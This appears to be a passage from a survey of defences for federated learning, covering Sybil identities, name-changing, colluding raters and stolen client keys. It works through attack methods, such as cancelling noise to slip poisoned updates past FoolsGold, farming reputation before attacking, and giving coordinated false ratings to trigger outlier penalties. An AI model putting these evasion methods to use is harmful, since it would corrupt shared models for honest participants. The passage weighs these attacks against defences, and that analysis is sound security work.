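The number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of clients. With 50 clients there are 1,225 pairs, and the whole calculation took less than 1.5 seconds; with 1,000 clients there would be 499,500 pairs. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (Werthenbach and Pouwelse, 2023) confirmed this growth and found that storing all the models used up the available memory. It also found that FoolsGold gave poor protection in networks without a central server, where each participant sees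 only its neighbours' models.

### Getting past FoolsGold

Sybils can make their updates look different without weakening the attack. Suppose two Sybils both want to send the harmful update $a$. One sends $a + z$ and the other $a - z$, where $z$ is random noise. The noise cancels out when the server adds the two together. If $z$ is at right angles to $a$, the similarity of the two updates is

$$\frac{\lVert a \rVert^2 - \lVert z \rVert^2}{\lVert a \rVert^2 + \lVert z \rVert^2}$$

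which is 0 if $z$ is as long as $a$. This attack worked on handwritten digits when the server compared all the parameters. The pictures have large black areas, so some parameters hardly matter, and the attacker can hide noise in them. When the server compared only the most influential 10% of parameters or fewer, the attack almost always failed. At 1%, however, honest clients also started to look alike, and accuracy fell.

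An attacker can also calculate its Sybils' similarity as the server would, and have them send poison only when it is low and noise otherwise. If they can poison only a quarter of their updates, the attacker needs four Sybils to send as much poison as one that poisons every update. With a very cautious similarity limit of 0.01, the attacker needed at least ten Sybils for every honest client with the relevant data. In the experiment where one client held all the 1s, that would be just ten Sybils. Fung and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with enough Sybils can defeat FoolsGold this way, although it wouldn't know in advance how many it needed.

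A lone attacker doesn't need any of these tricks, because it has no accomplices to resemble. It looks like an honest client with unusual data, and FoolsGold did worst against single attackers. In one such test, on records of network intrusions, FoolsGold also penalised an honest client for resembling the attacker. Fung and colleagues suggest adding Multi-Krum, set to allow for one malicious client. Together the two methods stopped five Sybils and a lone attacker at once, which neither did alone. But Multi-Krum has trouble with non-IID data, and a server that expected several independent attackers would have to let it discard more updates.

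FoolsGold may also exclude honest clients with similar data. Suppose two hospitals serve the same city and have a similarity of 0.9, while every other pair of clients has a similarity of 0.2. After rescaling, each hospital's $d_i$ is 0.125, so its final weight is 0. In the tests with evenly mixed data, random variation in training kept honest clients from looking alike. But adding up many rounds of updates could reduce that variation and make honest clients with similar data look more like Sybils.

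Werthenbach and Pouwelse's defence, SybilWall, adapts FoolsGold to networks without a server, and attackers with fewer Sybils were more successful against it. Defences based on similarity may therefore encourage attackers to use a few well-disguised identities instead of hundreds of crude ones.

### Starting again under a new name

If clients can register new identities at will, they can discard any reputation that falls below the starting score. *Fast, Private, and Protected* starts every client at 1, so a distrusted attacker could regain full trust by registering again. Even with a lower starting score, a client that registers again whenever its reputation nears the threshold can attack in every round.

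*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 1999) uses game theory to study how the ability to change names harms everyone else. In its model, players meet in random pairs and choose whether to cooperate or cheat. Each gains 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat gains 2 and the other loses 1. Everyone can see what each name has done before. In every round, some players leave and the same number of newcomers arrive.

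When names are permanent, players can refuse to cooperate with anyone who has just cheated. Cheating then doesn't pay, and nearly everyone cooperates. When names are free, a cheat can return as a newcomer. Established players can discourage this by sometimes cheating newcomers, which makes a new name costly. Friedman and Resnick call this "paying your dues". If a share $x$ of the players leaves in each round, the average gain per round falls from 1 to

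$$1 - \frac{x}{2 - x}$$

which is 0.95 if 10% leave and 0.89 if 20% do.

Honest newcomers start at this disadvantage too, although they have done nothing wrong. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large group where people occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement does significantly better. To deter cheating, an established name has to be worth more than a new one by at least what a cheat would gain. Nobody can tell an honest newcomer from a returning cheat, so both have to start with less. Trusting newcomers except when somebody has recently cheated would help little, because in a large group someone will make a mistake in almost every round, and newcomers would hardly ever be trusted.

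Federated learning isn't a game between random pairs, so the percentages don't carry over. The dilemma does, and it appears in the choice of starting score. *Secure and Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Co-Utility* starts newcomers at 0, the lowest possible reputation, so a client gains nothing by changing its name. To let newcomers in at all, the server has to look at some updates from clients without a reputation. It discards an update unseen with probability

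$$p_0 \left(1 - \min\left(\frac{r}{T},\ 1\right)\right)$$

where $r$ is the sender's reputation, $T$ is the level at which the server examines everything, and $p_0$ is the chance of discarding an update from a sender at 0.

If $p_0 = 0.9$ and $T = 0.5$, the server examines one in ten updates from newcomers, just over half of those from clients with a score of 0.25, and all of those from clients with a score of 0.5 or above. An honest newcomer sends ten updates on average before the server examines one, and the model learns nothing from that client until then. An attacker with ten new identities gets about one update examined per round. Lowering $p_0$ would help both the honest newcomer and the attacker.

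### Sybils that earn a reputation first

*OpenCLAW-Nexus* (May 2026) starts new identities at a reputation of 0.5 and relies on honest participants having earned higher scores. The system has no central server. Participants vote on whether to accept each new version of the model, with each vote weighted by the voter's reputation. An ordinary training round needs 67% of the total voting weight. New identities also have to wait 100 cycles before they can coordinate training or take part in votes that require a larger majority.

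In the main Sybil test, an attacker added 300 identities to a network of 1,000 honest participants. (The paper's text gives this as 30% of the network, which would imply 700 honest participants, but the label on the results gives 1,000.) The vote reached the right decision 84.2% of the time, compared with 62.8% when each new identity had to solve a computing puzzle before voting and 47.6% when votes depended on a fixed initial stake. The puzzle took only five seconds of processor time, so one processor could have created all 300 identities in 25 minutes.

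The Sybils in this test had the starting reputation of 0.5, while proven honest participants were above 0.85. The paper acknowledges that it doesn't analyse "reputation farming", in which an attacker behaves well before attacking. The effect on voting power is easy to calculate if honest participants are at 0.85:

| | New Sybils at 0.5 | Sybils that have earned 0.85 | One vote each |
|---|---|---|---|
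| Share of the vote held by 300 Sybils | 15% | 23% | 23% |
| Sybils needed to block a good model | about 840 | about 490 | about 490 |

Once the Sybils have earned the same reputation as everyone else, weighting votes by reputation gives no more protection than counting each vote equally. This can happen quickly, because the system's update rule raises an identity's reputation from 0.5 to 0.87 after five good results in a row. The 100-cycle wait delays the attacker's part in the most important votes, but the attacker could register its identities early.

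To earn those good results, each Sybil has to be chosen for training and send an update that improves accuracy. The attacker might train one honest update and send slightly altered copies from all its identities. The participants who test updates check whether each one helps, but the published design doesn't mention a check for near-copies. The design does penalise identities with suspiciously similar voting records, which would make it riskier for Sybils to vote together. But honest participants who judge models correctly will also tend to vote alike.

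### What an identity costs the attacker

*Fake or Compromised?* (Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr, 2024) compares three kinds of attacker by how much their attacks cost and how much damage they do. A fake-client attacker adds clients that have no real data. A compromising attacker takes over real clients. A hybrid attacker takes over a few real clients, trains an image generator on their data, and uses the generated images to plan an attack that many fake clients carry out.

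The prices are based on the assumptions that criminals sell control of infected devices for $1 each and that the buyer can't tell which devices run the target application. If only 1% do, the attacker has to buy about 100 devices to get one real client, so a real client costs about $100. A fake client costs $1 because any infected device will do.

The fake clients knew nothing about honest data and pushed the model towards a useless, randomly generated one. The other attackers estimated what honest updates looked like, then shifted their own updates as far in a harmful direction as they could without having them rejected. Mozaffari and colleagues tested all three with 1,000 clients, CIFAR-10 photographs and non-IID data. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the model lost when 10% of clients were malicious.

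| Aggregation rule | 112 fake ($112) | 1 compromised, 110 fake ($111) | 5 compromised, 106 fake ($500) | 100 compromised ($10,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median of each parameter | 27.0 | 42.5 | 42.6 | 43.0 |
| Cap on each update's length | 26.3 | 29.4 | 34.1 | 37.1 |
| Average without extreme values | 39.8 | 54.2 | 55.8 | 55.8 |
| Multi-Krum | 1.3 | 35.2 | 47.8 | 49.3 |

The $500 hybrid attack did more than 90% of the damage of the $10,000 attack under every rule. Multi-Krum handled the uninformed fakes well, but one compromised client was enough to make the fakes far more harmful. The generated images were essential to the attack, since Multi-Krum lost only 6.5 points when the attacker reused the five compromised clients' original images instead.

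The damage depended heavily on the task. When the model was trained on handwritten characters from 3,400 people using the median rule, 378 fake clients lowered its accuracy by only 2.5 points, and a hybrid attack with four compromised clients lowered it by 4.7. Mozaffari and colleagues didn't test FoolsGold, which might do well against the hybrid attack because all the malicious clients send the same harmful update. The attacker could respond by adding noise to each update that cancels out across the clients.

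None of these defences kept reputations. Doing so would make fake clients less useful, because they would start with a newcomer's score. But fakes are so much cheaper than compromised clients that a modest penalty wouldn't change the attacker's choice. If influence is proportional to reputation, a compromised client with a reputation of 0.8 costs the attacker $125 per unit of influence, while a fake client with a starting score of 0.1 costs $10 per unit. Fakes would remain cheaper unless newcomers started below 0.008, which would shut out honest newcomers almost completely.

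### Fees and deposits

The organisers can instead make identities more expensive by charging an entry fee. In the 1,000-client example above, a $50 fee would raise the cost of the attack with 112 fake clients from $112 to $5,712. Above about $88, the attack would cost more than taking over 100 real clients, which have already paid the fee. Raising the fee further would add little protection, since a determined attacker would switch to compromising real clients. But even at $88, the 1,000 honest clients would pay $88,000 in total.

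Friedman and Resnick also point out that a fee doesn't affect everyone equally. In one of their examples, wealthy players care about money only a hundredth as much as poor ones. A fee that feels like a loss of 1 unit to a wealthy player feels like a loss of 100 to a poor one, while a typical player can expect to gain only about 10 units from taking part. A fee high enough to deter a rich competitor could similarly keep out a rural clinic whose patients are missing from everyone else's data.

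Computing puzzles have the same weakness, because solving one takes a much larger share of a battery-powered sensor's resources than it does of an attacker's rack of processors. Friedman and Resnick also point out that time spent on slow registration is wasted, whereas the organisers can use the money from a fee.

A refundable deposit is cheaper for honest clients, who get their money back when they leave. It makes whitewashing expensive, because the attacker loses a deposit with every name it abandons after being caught. Someone has to decide who has misbehaved, which Friedman and Resnick saw as a drawback on the open internet, but in federated learning the server can do it. The deterrent still depends on the server detecting the misbehaviour. An attacker with 300 identities and a $100 deposit on each would need $30,000 in advance, but would get it all back if the server never flagged any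 of them.

### One identity per person

Friedman and Resnick's preferred solution is to give each person only one anonymous identifier per community. An intermediary checks the person's real identity and keeps a list of everyone who has received an identifier. The person creates a new pair of keys, disguises the public key by multiplying it by a random number, and sends it to the intermediary. The intermediary signs the disguised key without seeing the original. The person then removes the disguise, which leaves a valid signature on the original key. Other participants can see that the intermediary approved the key, but even the intermediary can't tell whose it is.

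With such identifiers, a newcomer can't be a past cheater under a new name, so the community can trust newcomers from the start. In the model, this brings cooperation back to nearly 100%. But someone could get several identifiers by using other people's real identities.

More recent schemes, known as proof of personhood, also try to give each human one credential. In some, people attend in-person meetings held at the same time in different places, since nobody can be at two at once. World ID scans a person's iris and checks that it hasn't been registered before. Idena has everyone solve puzzles during the same two-minute window, which limits how many accounts one person can validate. This follows Douceur's principle that tests must be simultaneous, but it works only if AI can't solve the puzzles. Each approach excludes some people, such as those who can't attend a meeting, don't live near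 a scanner or don't want to hand over biometric data.

These schemes could suit projects in which volunteers train a model on their own phones. They are a poor fit for federations of organisations or sensors, because a company with 500 employees could obtain 500 credentials, and one person may legitimately run a thousand sensors. For hospitals or banks, the equivalent is to check that each applicant is a separate legal body and that no other member controls it.

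## What if those who rate the clients lie?

In the schemes described so far, one trusted server usually judges the updates. Decentralised federated learning has no server, so each client sends its model directly to its neighbours, the clients it is connected to, and combines the models it receives. It may also ask its neighbours for their opinions of each other. Elsewhere, several organisations hire clients from the same pool and share their opinions of them, as the task publishers do in the scheme by Kang and colleagues. In both cases, a client's reputation depends partly on raters who may gain by lying.

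Bad-mouthing means giving a client a falsely low rating, and ballot stuffing means giving a falsely high one. In collusion, several raters coordinate their lies. A publisher could bad-mouth a good hospital so that rivals don't hire it, while a poisoning client could use accomplices or its own fake identities to rate it highly.

### Three liars among ten raters

Suppose ten raters score a client from 0 to 1, and the federation excludes clients with an average below 0.5. Seven raters are honest and three collude. If the client is poisoning the model, the honest raters give it 0.3 and the colluders give it 1, so it averages 0.51 and stays. If the client is honest and the colluders want it removed, the honest raters give it 0.7 and the colluders give it 0, so it averages 0.49 and the federation excludes it.

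| | Poisoning client | Honest client |
|---|---|---|
| Honest ratings only | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Plain average of all ten | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Median | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Average weighted by the raters' own reputations | 0.37 | 0.63 |

With the plain average, three liars can keep an attacker in or push an honest client out. The median doesn't change with three or four liars, but five would raise the poisoning client's median to 0.65. In a sparse network fewer liars are enough, because three are a majority among five neighbours.

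The median can also ignore the ratings of an honest minority. Suppose a specialist clinic's updates help four of ten hospitals, which rate it 0.9, and are useless to the other six, which rate it 0.3. The average is 0.54 but the median is 0.3, so using the median would exclude the clinic. The four high ratings are honest, but they look the same as ballot stuffing.

The weighted average in the table assumes that the honest raters have reputations of 0.8 and the colluders 0.2. If the colluders had also earned 0.8, the results would again be 0.51 and 0.49. A client can earn that reputation by sending good updates, but good updates are weak evidence that its ratings are honest.

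### EigenTrust and the need for trusted peers

Weighting raters by reputation is circular, because the raters' reputations depend on other raters. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina (2003) solved this for file-sharing networks in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*. Each peer $i$ takes the number of good downloads it has had from peer $j$ and subtracts the number of bad ones to get $s_{ij}$. It then replaces negative results with 0 and rescales its ratings so that they add up to one:

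$$c_{ij} = \frac{\max(s_{ij}, 0)}{\sum_k \max(s_{ik}, 0)}$$

Every peer therefore has the same total amount of trust to give. A ballot stuffer can give an accomplice all of it but no more, and a bad-mouther can only withhold trust. The drawback is that a stranger and a peer with a terrible record both get 0.

The global trust in peer $j$ is the sum of these ratings, each multiplied by the global trust in the rater. The system starts from a guess and repeats the calculation until the trust values barely change, which took fewer than ten repetitions in a simulated network of 1,000 peers.

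The result is the same as if someone walked through the network at random, moving from one peer to another with a probability equal to the first peer's trust in the second. A peer's global trust is the share of time the walker spends there. If colluders trust only each other and honest peers give them even a little trust, the walker eventually reaches the colluders and never leaves, so they end up with all the global trust.

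EigenTrust prevents this by choosing some peers to trust in advance. At each step, the walker has a probability $a$ of jumping to one of them:

$$t_j = (1-a)\sum_i c_{ij}\, t_i + a\, p_j$$

Here $t_j$ is the global trust in peer $j$, and $p_j$ is its share of the advance trust. Suppose $a = 0.2$ and honest peers give 10% of their trust to a group of colluders. The honest peers' total share $h$ then satisfies $h = 0.8 \times 0.9\,h + 0.2$, so $h$ is 0.71 and the colluders have 29% of the trust instead of all of it. If honest peers gave them only 1%, the colluders would have 4%.

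Kamvar and colleagues call the pre-trusted peers "essential" and warn against including any member of a colluding group. They suggest choosing very few, such as the network's designers. In a federation of hospitals, the founding hospitals could take this role, but the others would have to trust them much as they would trust a server.

In simulations where 40% of peers colluded, about 87% of downloads were bad without EigenTrust and about 10% with it. Honest mistakes alone would have made 5% bad. The attackers did better when some of them acted as "spies", who supplied only good files and used the trust they earned to praise accomplices who supplied bad ones. By providing 500 good files, the attackers caused about 5,000 bad downloads this way, compared with about 2,500 when each attacker mixed good and bad files itself. In 2007, Donato, Paniccia and colleagues also reported that EigenTrust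 did well against three kinds of coalition but poorly against one that combined two types of malicious peer. In federated learning, a spy would be a client that trains honestly and lies only about others.

There is a theoretical reason to trust some peers in advance. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (Prost, 2026) cites a proof that no symmetric reputation rule can withstand Sybil attacks. A symmetric rule considers only the pattern of ratings, not who the raters are, so an attacker can copy the honest network's pattern with fake identities. Pre-trusted peers break the symmetry and limit such attacks, although Prost notes that EigenTrust isn't fully Sybil-proof.

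Prost's design for ranking scientific work uses several signals and takes the lowest, so colluders gain little by inflating just one. In simulations, collusion rings lost rank once they went beyond a small scale. The design also made honest authors' ranks match the quality of their work less closely.

### Mixing in first-hand experience

A rater can also protect itself by relying partly on its own experience. In the scheme by Kang and colleagues, a publisher first combines the other publishers' opinions into a "recommended" opinion, which is a weighted average of their belief, distrust and uncertainty values. The publisher then adds its own opinion to avoid "collusion cheating" by the others.

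Marroqui Penalva, Martínez Beltrán and colleagues (2025) do something similar in *RepuNet*, a system for federations without a server. Each client scores its neighbours on how similar their models are to its own, how much their parameters have changed, how late their models arrive and how many messages they send. It can then mix its score $R_{\text{own}}$ with the plain average of the scores it receives:

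$$R = \eta\, R_{\text{own}} + (1-\eta)\, \bar{R}_{\text{received}}$$

In the earlier example, each of the seven honest raters gives the poisoning client 0.3 and receives nine other ratings, three of them false, which average 0.53. If $\eta = 0.5$, the combined score is 0.42, so the rater still excludes the client. It would do so as long as its own rating made up more than about 14% of the combined score.

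However, in *RepuNet*'s published algorithm, each client stores the mixed score and sends it to its neighbours, so honest clients pass part of the lie on to each other. Ignoring older scores, which the system also uses, the honest raters' result would gradually rise from 0.42 to 0.48. Sending only first-hand scores would avoid this.

Kang and colleagues give more weight to publishers who often work with a client, which creates another weakness. Suppose three colluding publishers hire their accomplice three times as often as usual, and the weights equal these frequencies. The recommended score rises from 0.53 to 0.72. The honest publisher averages this equally with its own score of 0.3 and gets 0.51, which is enough to admit the accomplice. A publisher that has never worked with the client needs protection most, but it has no score of its own to offset the recommended one.

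Neither paper tests these defences against raters who lie. Kang and colleagues simulated bad workers and assumed that the publisher, which combines the updates, isn't malicious. Marroqui Penalva and colleagues set out to stop poisoning, deliberate delays and floods of messages. In tests with up to 25 clients and non-IID data, they reported F1 scores above 95% for handwritten digits and about 76% for CIFAR-10 photographs.

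### An experiment with false ratings

von der Assen, Hunkeler and colleagues (2024) did test an attack on the ratings, in *Reputation System based on Distributed Ledger to Secure Decentralized Federated Learning*. Ten clients, all connected to each other, trained a model on handwritten digits for ten rounds. Each client compared the others' models with its own by cosine similarity, cubed the result to magnify differences, and recorded it as its opinion. A program on a shared ledger averaged the opinions about each client.

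The program also penalised outliers. If the standard deviation of all the reputations was at least 5, and a client's reputation was $z \geq 1$ standard deviations from the median, the program divided that reputation by $(2z)^2$.

The first tests used honest ratings and poisoned models. Accuracy stayed high even when half of the clients added a lot of random noise to their models. Krum did slightly worse, and accuracy with FedAvg fell quickly. In a run with four attackers, the clients split into two groups that rated their own members highly. The attackers rated each other even higher than the honest clients rated each other, and these ratings were honest because the attackers' models really were similar.

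In the test of false ratings, some clients sent random opinions from round five. This disturbed everyone's reputation, but von der Assen and colleagues report that the attackers' reputations fell to zero, so honest clients stopped using their models. It's hard to see why the attackers' reputations fell, because the published rule penalises clients that receive unusual ratings, not those that give them. The paper's text doesn't give the number of attackers.

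Random ratings are a weak attack. In the ten-rater example, three random raters would give the poisoning client 0.5 on average, which would raise its overall score from 0.30 to 0.36, whereas three colluders raised it to 0.51.

Colluders could also use the outlier penalty against an honest client. Suppose every client deserves a reputation of 70 out of 100, but three of one client's nine raters give it 0. That client's average rating falls to 47, which is 3.3 standard deviations below the median. The rule then divides 47 by about 44, leaving the client with a reputation of 1. With only two liars, the standard deviation would be 4.7, just too low to trigger the penalty.

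### What a blockchain contributes

The ledger in that experiment was a blockchain, a list of records that many computers keep copies of. Each block of records contains a hash, a short code calculated from the contents of the previous block. If someone alters an old rating, that block's hash no longer matches the one in the next block, and the other copies reveal the change.

In the scheme by Kang and colleagues, selected base stations and roadside units maintain the blockchain, and publishers sign their opinions, so a publisher can't secretly change a rating or deny having given it. The survey *Blockchain-empowered Federated Learning* (2024) describes this kind of blockchain as a transparent and open ledger. A blockchain can also run the program that combines the ratings, as in the ten-client experiment, so everyone can check that the program follows the agreed rule.

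But a blockchain can't make a rating true. If a publisher lies and gives an honest hospital a 0, the blockchain permanently stores that false rating with the publisher's signature. In *Distributed Ledger-based Gossiping for Decentralized Federated Learning*, the thesis behind the ten-client system, Hunkeler (2024) similarly notes that a client can use the ledger correctly and still send a harmful update.

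A permanent record makes it easier to catch liars later. If a publisher praised 20 clients and others then found 15 of them poisoning models, everyone could give that publisher's opinions less weight. But public ratings can also make honest raters more cautious. Prost cites research showing that fear of retaliation biases public feedback, and that eBay ratings were overwhelmingly positive and largely reciprocal.

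The time and money needed to run von der Assen and colleagues' system depend on the blockchain. With the fastest setting, the system took 0.47 seconds to combine the models, compared with 0.33 for Krum and 0.03 for FedAvg. With new blocks every 12 seconds, as on the public Ethereum blockchain, it took 9.08 seconds. At April 2024 prices, one training run on Ethereum would have cost about $13 with three clients and $79 with ten. The cost grows quickly because every client can rate every other.

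### Ratings that others can check, or never see

Ratings are harder to fake if others can repeat the test behind them. In *OpenCLAW-Nexus*, participants check models on a public benchmark, so anyone can run the same check and compare the result with a suspicious vote. But an attacker can tune its update to the public examples. Peer prediction needs no benchmark. It rewards raters according to how their ratings compare with those of others, but Prost notes that it assumes raters don't collude.

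A client can also ignore everyone else's opinions. Herath, Mahangade and Bagchi (2025), at Purdue University, take this approach in *A Lightweight Reputation-Based Mechanism for Incentivizing Cooperation in Decentralized Federated Learning*. Each client keeps a private table of its own dealings with the others. To decide whom to ask for a model, client $i$ gives client $j$ the score

$$P_{ij} = (\gamma_T T_{ij} + \gamma_R O_{ij})\, Q_{ij}$$

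where $Q_{ij}$ is the share of $i$'s requests that $j$ has answered. $T_{ij}$ is the share of $j$'s models that $i$ kept after removing outliers with Multi-Krum, and $O_{ij}$ is the share of rounds in which $i$ didn't ask $j$ for a model. The weights $\gamma_T$ and $\gamma_R$ add up to one. A similar score decides whose requests to answer first.

Suppose the weights are equal, $T_{ij}$ is 0.8 and $O_{ij}$ is 0.5. A client that has answered nine out of ten requests then scores 0.59, while one that has answered only one out of ten scores 0.07.

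Herath and colleagues tested the mechanism on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 photographs with 20 clients (five selfish) and with 50 clients (ten selfish). All clients could request eight models per round. Cooperative clients sent up to five and selfish ones between zero and four, depending on the test. Cooperative clients received more models on average and ended up with more accurate ones. Selfish clients did better the more they shared. Giving more weight to $T_{ij}$ widened the gap in the number of models received.

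The paper also claims protection against malicious clients, but its experiments include only selfish ones. Bad-mouthing and ballot stuffing can't affect the scores, since clients don't share ratings. But each client then has to learn about all the others by itself, which the published formula makes difficult. All values start at zero, so a client that $i$ has never asked scores 0 and ranks below any partner with a positive score. Even if they tried new partners systematically, each of the 50 clients would need at least seven rounds to ask all the others once. An attacker could also send good models to half of the clients and poisoned ones to the rest, and those receiving good models would get no warning from the others.

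## What happens to a reputation when a client's identity is stolen or spoofed?

The server attaches each reputation score to a label, such as a public key or a device number. If an attacker can act under a client's label, the server trusts the attacker as much as it would trust the client, and it records the attacker's behavior as the client's own. The score is then misleading even if the server judges every update correctly and every rater is honest.

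### Three ways to act as another client

An attacker who steals a client's private key or password can use it from another machine. *Chained Attacks on Drone-Based Federated Learning* (Sabo, Alkharsh and colleagues, 2026) lists several possible sources of stolen credentials: a captured or crashed drone, the supply chain, an insider, or insecure delivery of keys over the air. The attacker's signatures are valid, so checking them doesn't reveal the theft.

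If the server recognises clients by something the sender states, such as a device number or a network address, an attacker can spoof that identifier without knowing a secret.

An attacker who compromises a device controls the real client, including its key and data. Mozaffari and colleagues associate this attack with large, well-protected applications such as Google's phone keyboard, where fake clients have trouble joining. An attacker might take over phones with malware or by tricking their owners. This is expensive, as the discussion of Sybils showed, so studies usually assume the attacker controls less than 1% of clients.

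A defence has to test for something the attacker lacks, and that differs between the three cases:

| | Victim's label | Victim's key | Victim's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofed identifier | Yes | No | No |
| Stolen credential | Yes | Yes | Usually not |
| Compromised device | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### The thief's gain and the victim's loss

Suppose a client has a reputation of 0.9, and the server uses a moving average with $a = 0.95$ and excludes clients below 0.5. A thief takes over the identity and sends only poisoned updates, and the server gives each a round score of 0. Each zero multiplies the reputation by 0.95, so it is 0.51 after 11 rounds and 0.49 after 12, and the thief can attack 12 times before being excluded. A newcomer that started at 0.5, as in *OpenCLAW-Nexus*, would fall below the threshold after one attack.

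The thief's updates also count for more. If nine other clients have reputations of 0.8 and everyone reports the same amount of data, the thief supplies 11% of the first reputation-weighted average, while a newcomer at 0.5 would supply 6.5%. A thief whose poisoned updates earned round scores of 0.6 could keep submitting them indefinitely, because its reputation would never fall below 0.6.

The server then excludes the victim. When the real client comes back, it has a reputation of 0.49 and the server turns it away, although one round with a score of 0.9 would lift it above 0.5. If the server let it return, the client would need 28 such rounds to reach 0.8.

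A harsher penalty limits the thief to fewer attacks but doesn't protect the victim's reputation. If each bad round cuts the reputation by 20% instead of 5%, the thief can attack only three times, but the victim is left with a score of 0.46, slightly lower than after 12 attacks under the milder penalty.

The attacker may even want the client to be excluded. A company with a copy of a competitor's key could send random numbers as the competitor's updates until the server removed the competitor, without having to plant a backdoor or evade any filter.

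### The Newcastle experiment

In July 2026, Sabo and colleagues at Newcastle University tested whether a server would accept an impostor with a copied key. Five Raspberry Pi computers stood in for drones and trained a model using Flower, with encrypted connections and a list of approved public keys. A sixth, the impostor, had a copy of client 2's private key.

While client 2 was connected, the server refused the impostor, because Flower allows only one active session per key. The researchers then forced client 2 off the wireless network and tried again. The run had five rounds, in which clients first trained the model and then evaluated the combined result:

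| Round | Client 2's identity | Results the server received |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The real client takes part | Five updates, five evaluations |
| 2 | The real client loses its connection partway through | Five updates, four evaluations, one failure |
| 3 | The impostor connects with the copied key | Four updates, five evaluations |
| 4 and 5 | The impostor takes part fully | Five updates and five evaluations per round |

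The impostor got in about 58 seconds after the disconnection, roughly one round later. The server sent it the shared model and aggregated two of its updates. The server raised no security alert and recorded the loss of client 2 as an ordinary dropout.

This was one small run, and the researchers gave the impostor the key, so the result doesn't show how hard it would be to steal one. They report no poisoned updates from the impostor, and the server kept no reputations, so the experiment demonstrates unauthorised access but not how much damage an attacker could do with a trusted identity. The wireless network lacked an optional protection against forged disconnection messages. That protection would have made it harder to force client 2 off, but an attacker could still wait for a client to lose power or move out of range.

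Sabo and colleagues argue that the weakness is in federated learning generally, because servers tolerate frequent dropouts and treat a valid credential as proof of identity. They tested only Flower, and reported the problem to its developers before submitting the paper.

### Harm from the disconnection alone

Forcing clients offline lowered accuracy considerably even without an impostor. In separate tests with ten Raspberry Pis and CIFAR-10 photographs, Sabo and colleagues disconnected two clients in round 5, four in round 6, six in round 7 and eight in round 8. After ten rounds, the attack had reduced accuracy from 57.0% to 49.8% with IID data and from 55.4% to 39.6% with non-IID data. On more powerful computers, the losses were smaller, at 2.3 percentage points with IID data and 7.9 with non-IID data.

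The researchers also removed two clients with many examples of particular classes. One had 3,409 pictures of a single class, 59% of its data. Without these two clients, which held 31% of all the data, the model took seven rounds to get close to 50% accuracy, whereas with them it reached 50% in four. The researchers conclude that losing such specialists is worse than losing other clients with the same amount of data, but they don't report a run that compares the two.

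A reputation system could add to the harm. In FLARE, for instance, an attacker who kept disconnecting an honest drone would lower the timing part of its reputation, even without the drone's key.

### Which score does a returning key get?

When the impostor connected, the server gave it a new node number, although the key was the same as before. The server in the experiment didn't keep reputations, so the effect on them can only be inferred.

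If the server had tied each score to the node number, it would have treated the thief as a newcomer. The thief wouldn't have inherited the victim's score, and its attacks wouldn't have lowered that score. But an honest drone would also have become a newcomer whenever it lost its signal. A client with a bad record could have exploited this by disconnecting and returning with a clean one, a form of whitewashing that doesn't require a new key.

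If the server ties reputation scores to each client's cryptographic key, honest clients keep their reputations when they drop out and rejoin, and bad clients can't shed theirs as easily. But anyone who steals a client's key also gets that client's reputation.

A release announced in November 2025 changed how Flower assigns node numbers (Flower, 2025). Administrators can now register and unregister keys by command. In the example in Flower's guide, each key gets a node number at registration and keeps it when the client connects. A score tied to that number would therefore probably follow the key, and anyone who stole the key would inherit the score. The guide warns administrators to store credentials safely because the system's security depends on them.

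The rule of one session per key could also hurt the victim, because the server would presumably refuse the real drone if it tried to return while the impostor was connected. The refusal would be a useful warning that two machines were trying to use one key, but only if the server reported it.

### What each defence can stop

The following table gives the main defences and the cases in which they help.

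| Defence | Stolen credential | Spoofed identifier | Compromised device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature on every message | No | Yes | No |
| Key held in hardware | Yes, unless the thief has the device | Yes | No |
| Fingerprint of the chip | Yes, unless the thief has the device | Yes | No |
| Remote attestation of training | Yes, if the report identifies the device | Yes, if the report identifies the device | Altered software only |
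| Key rotation | Limits how long the thief can attack | No | No |
| Revocation | Once somebody notices | No | Once somebody notices |
| Decentralised identifier | No, but the owner can replace the key and keep the score | Yes, if the server checks signatures | No |
| Probation after a disconnection | Limits the damage | Limits the damage if the victim was offline | No |
| Comparison with the client's own past | Sometimes | Sometimes | Only if its updates change noticeably |

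Spoofing is the easiest of the three cases to prevent. Flower's signature check prevents it because an attacker who knows only a client's public key can't sign messages as that client. The other two cases require more than a signature.

### Tying the key to the device

If a client's private key is stored in an ordinary file, malware or anyone who recovers the device may be able to copy it. A safer design generates the key inside a protected chip, which signs messages on request but never releases the key. Someone who breaks into the device's software can't copy the key to another machine, but they can have the chip sign poisoned updates for as long as they control the device.

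A chip can also have a physical fingerprint. Small manufacturing differences make chips of the same design respond slightly differently to the same electrical test. The server can record a chip's responses to some tests at registration and repeat one of those tests later. A copied key isn't enough to pass, because the thief's chip gives different responses. The server has to allow for small changes due to temperature and age, though. An attacker who has the original chip can still obtain the right responses.

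Such hardware isn't yet common where theft is most likely. Sabo and colleagues report that few commercial drone swarms have specialised security hardware, because it uses scarce battery and computing power. They suggest that a returning client could prove it is still running on the same hardware, but leave the design and testing to future work.

### Checking what the device did

Remote attestation lets one machine check what software another is running. *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (2025) describes a typical attestation report, which contains a hash of the running code, data about the execution and a signature made with a key that the hardware manufacturer has endorsed. If someone has changed the code, its hash no longer matches that of the approved version.

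Many systems use attestation to check the server. In *Private Computation Space* (2026), a design for agriculture, the attestation report covers the cloud machine's operating system, startup settings and program, to show that the machine can be trusted with confidential data. To protect a client's reputation, the server needs a report from the client instead.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats*, built such a system, called Sentinel. Each round has four steps:

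1. The server sends the client the model and a new random number, called a challenge.
2. The client trains. A recorder in a protected part of its processor logs which program steps run and how the program uses important values, such as the training data and the model's parameters.
3. The protected hardware signs the log, the update and the challenge together.
4. The server checks the signature and compares the log with the expected training process. If they don't match, it rejects the update.

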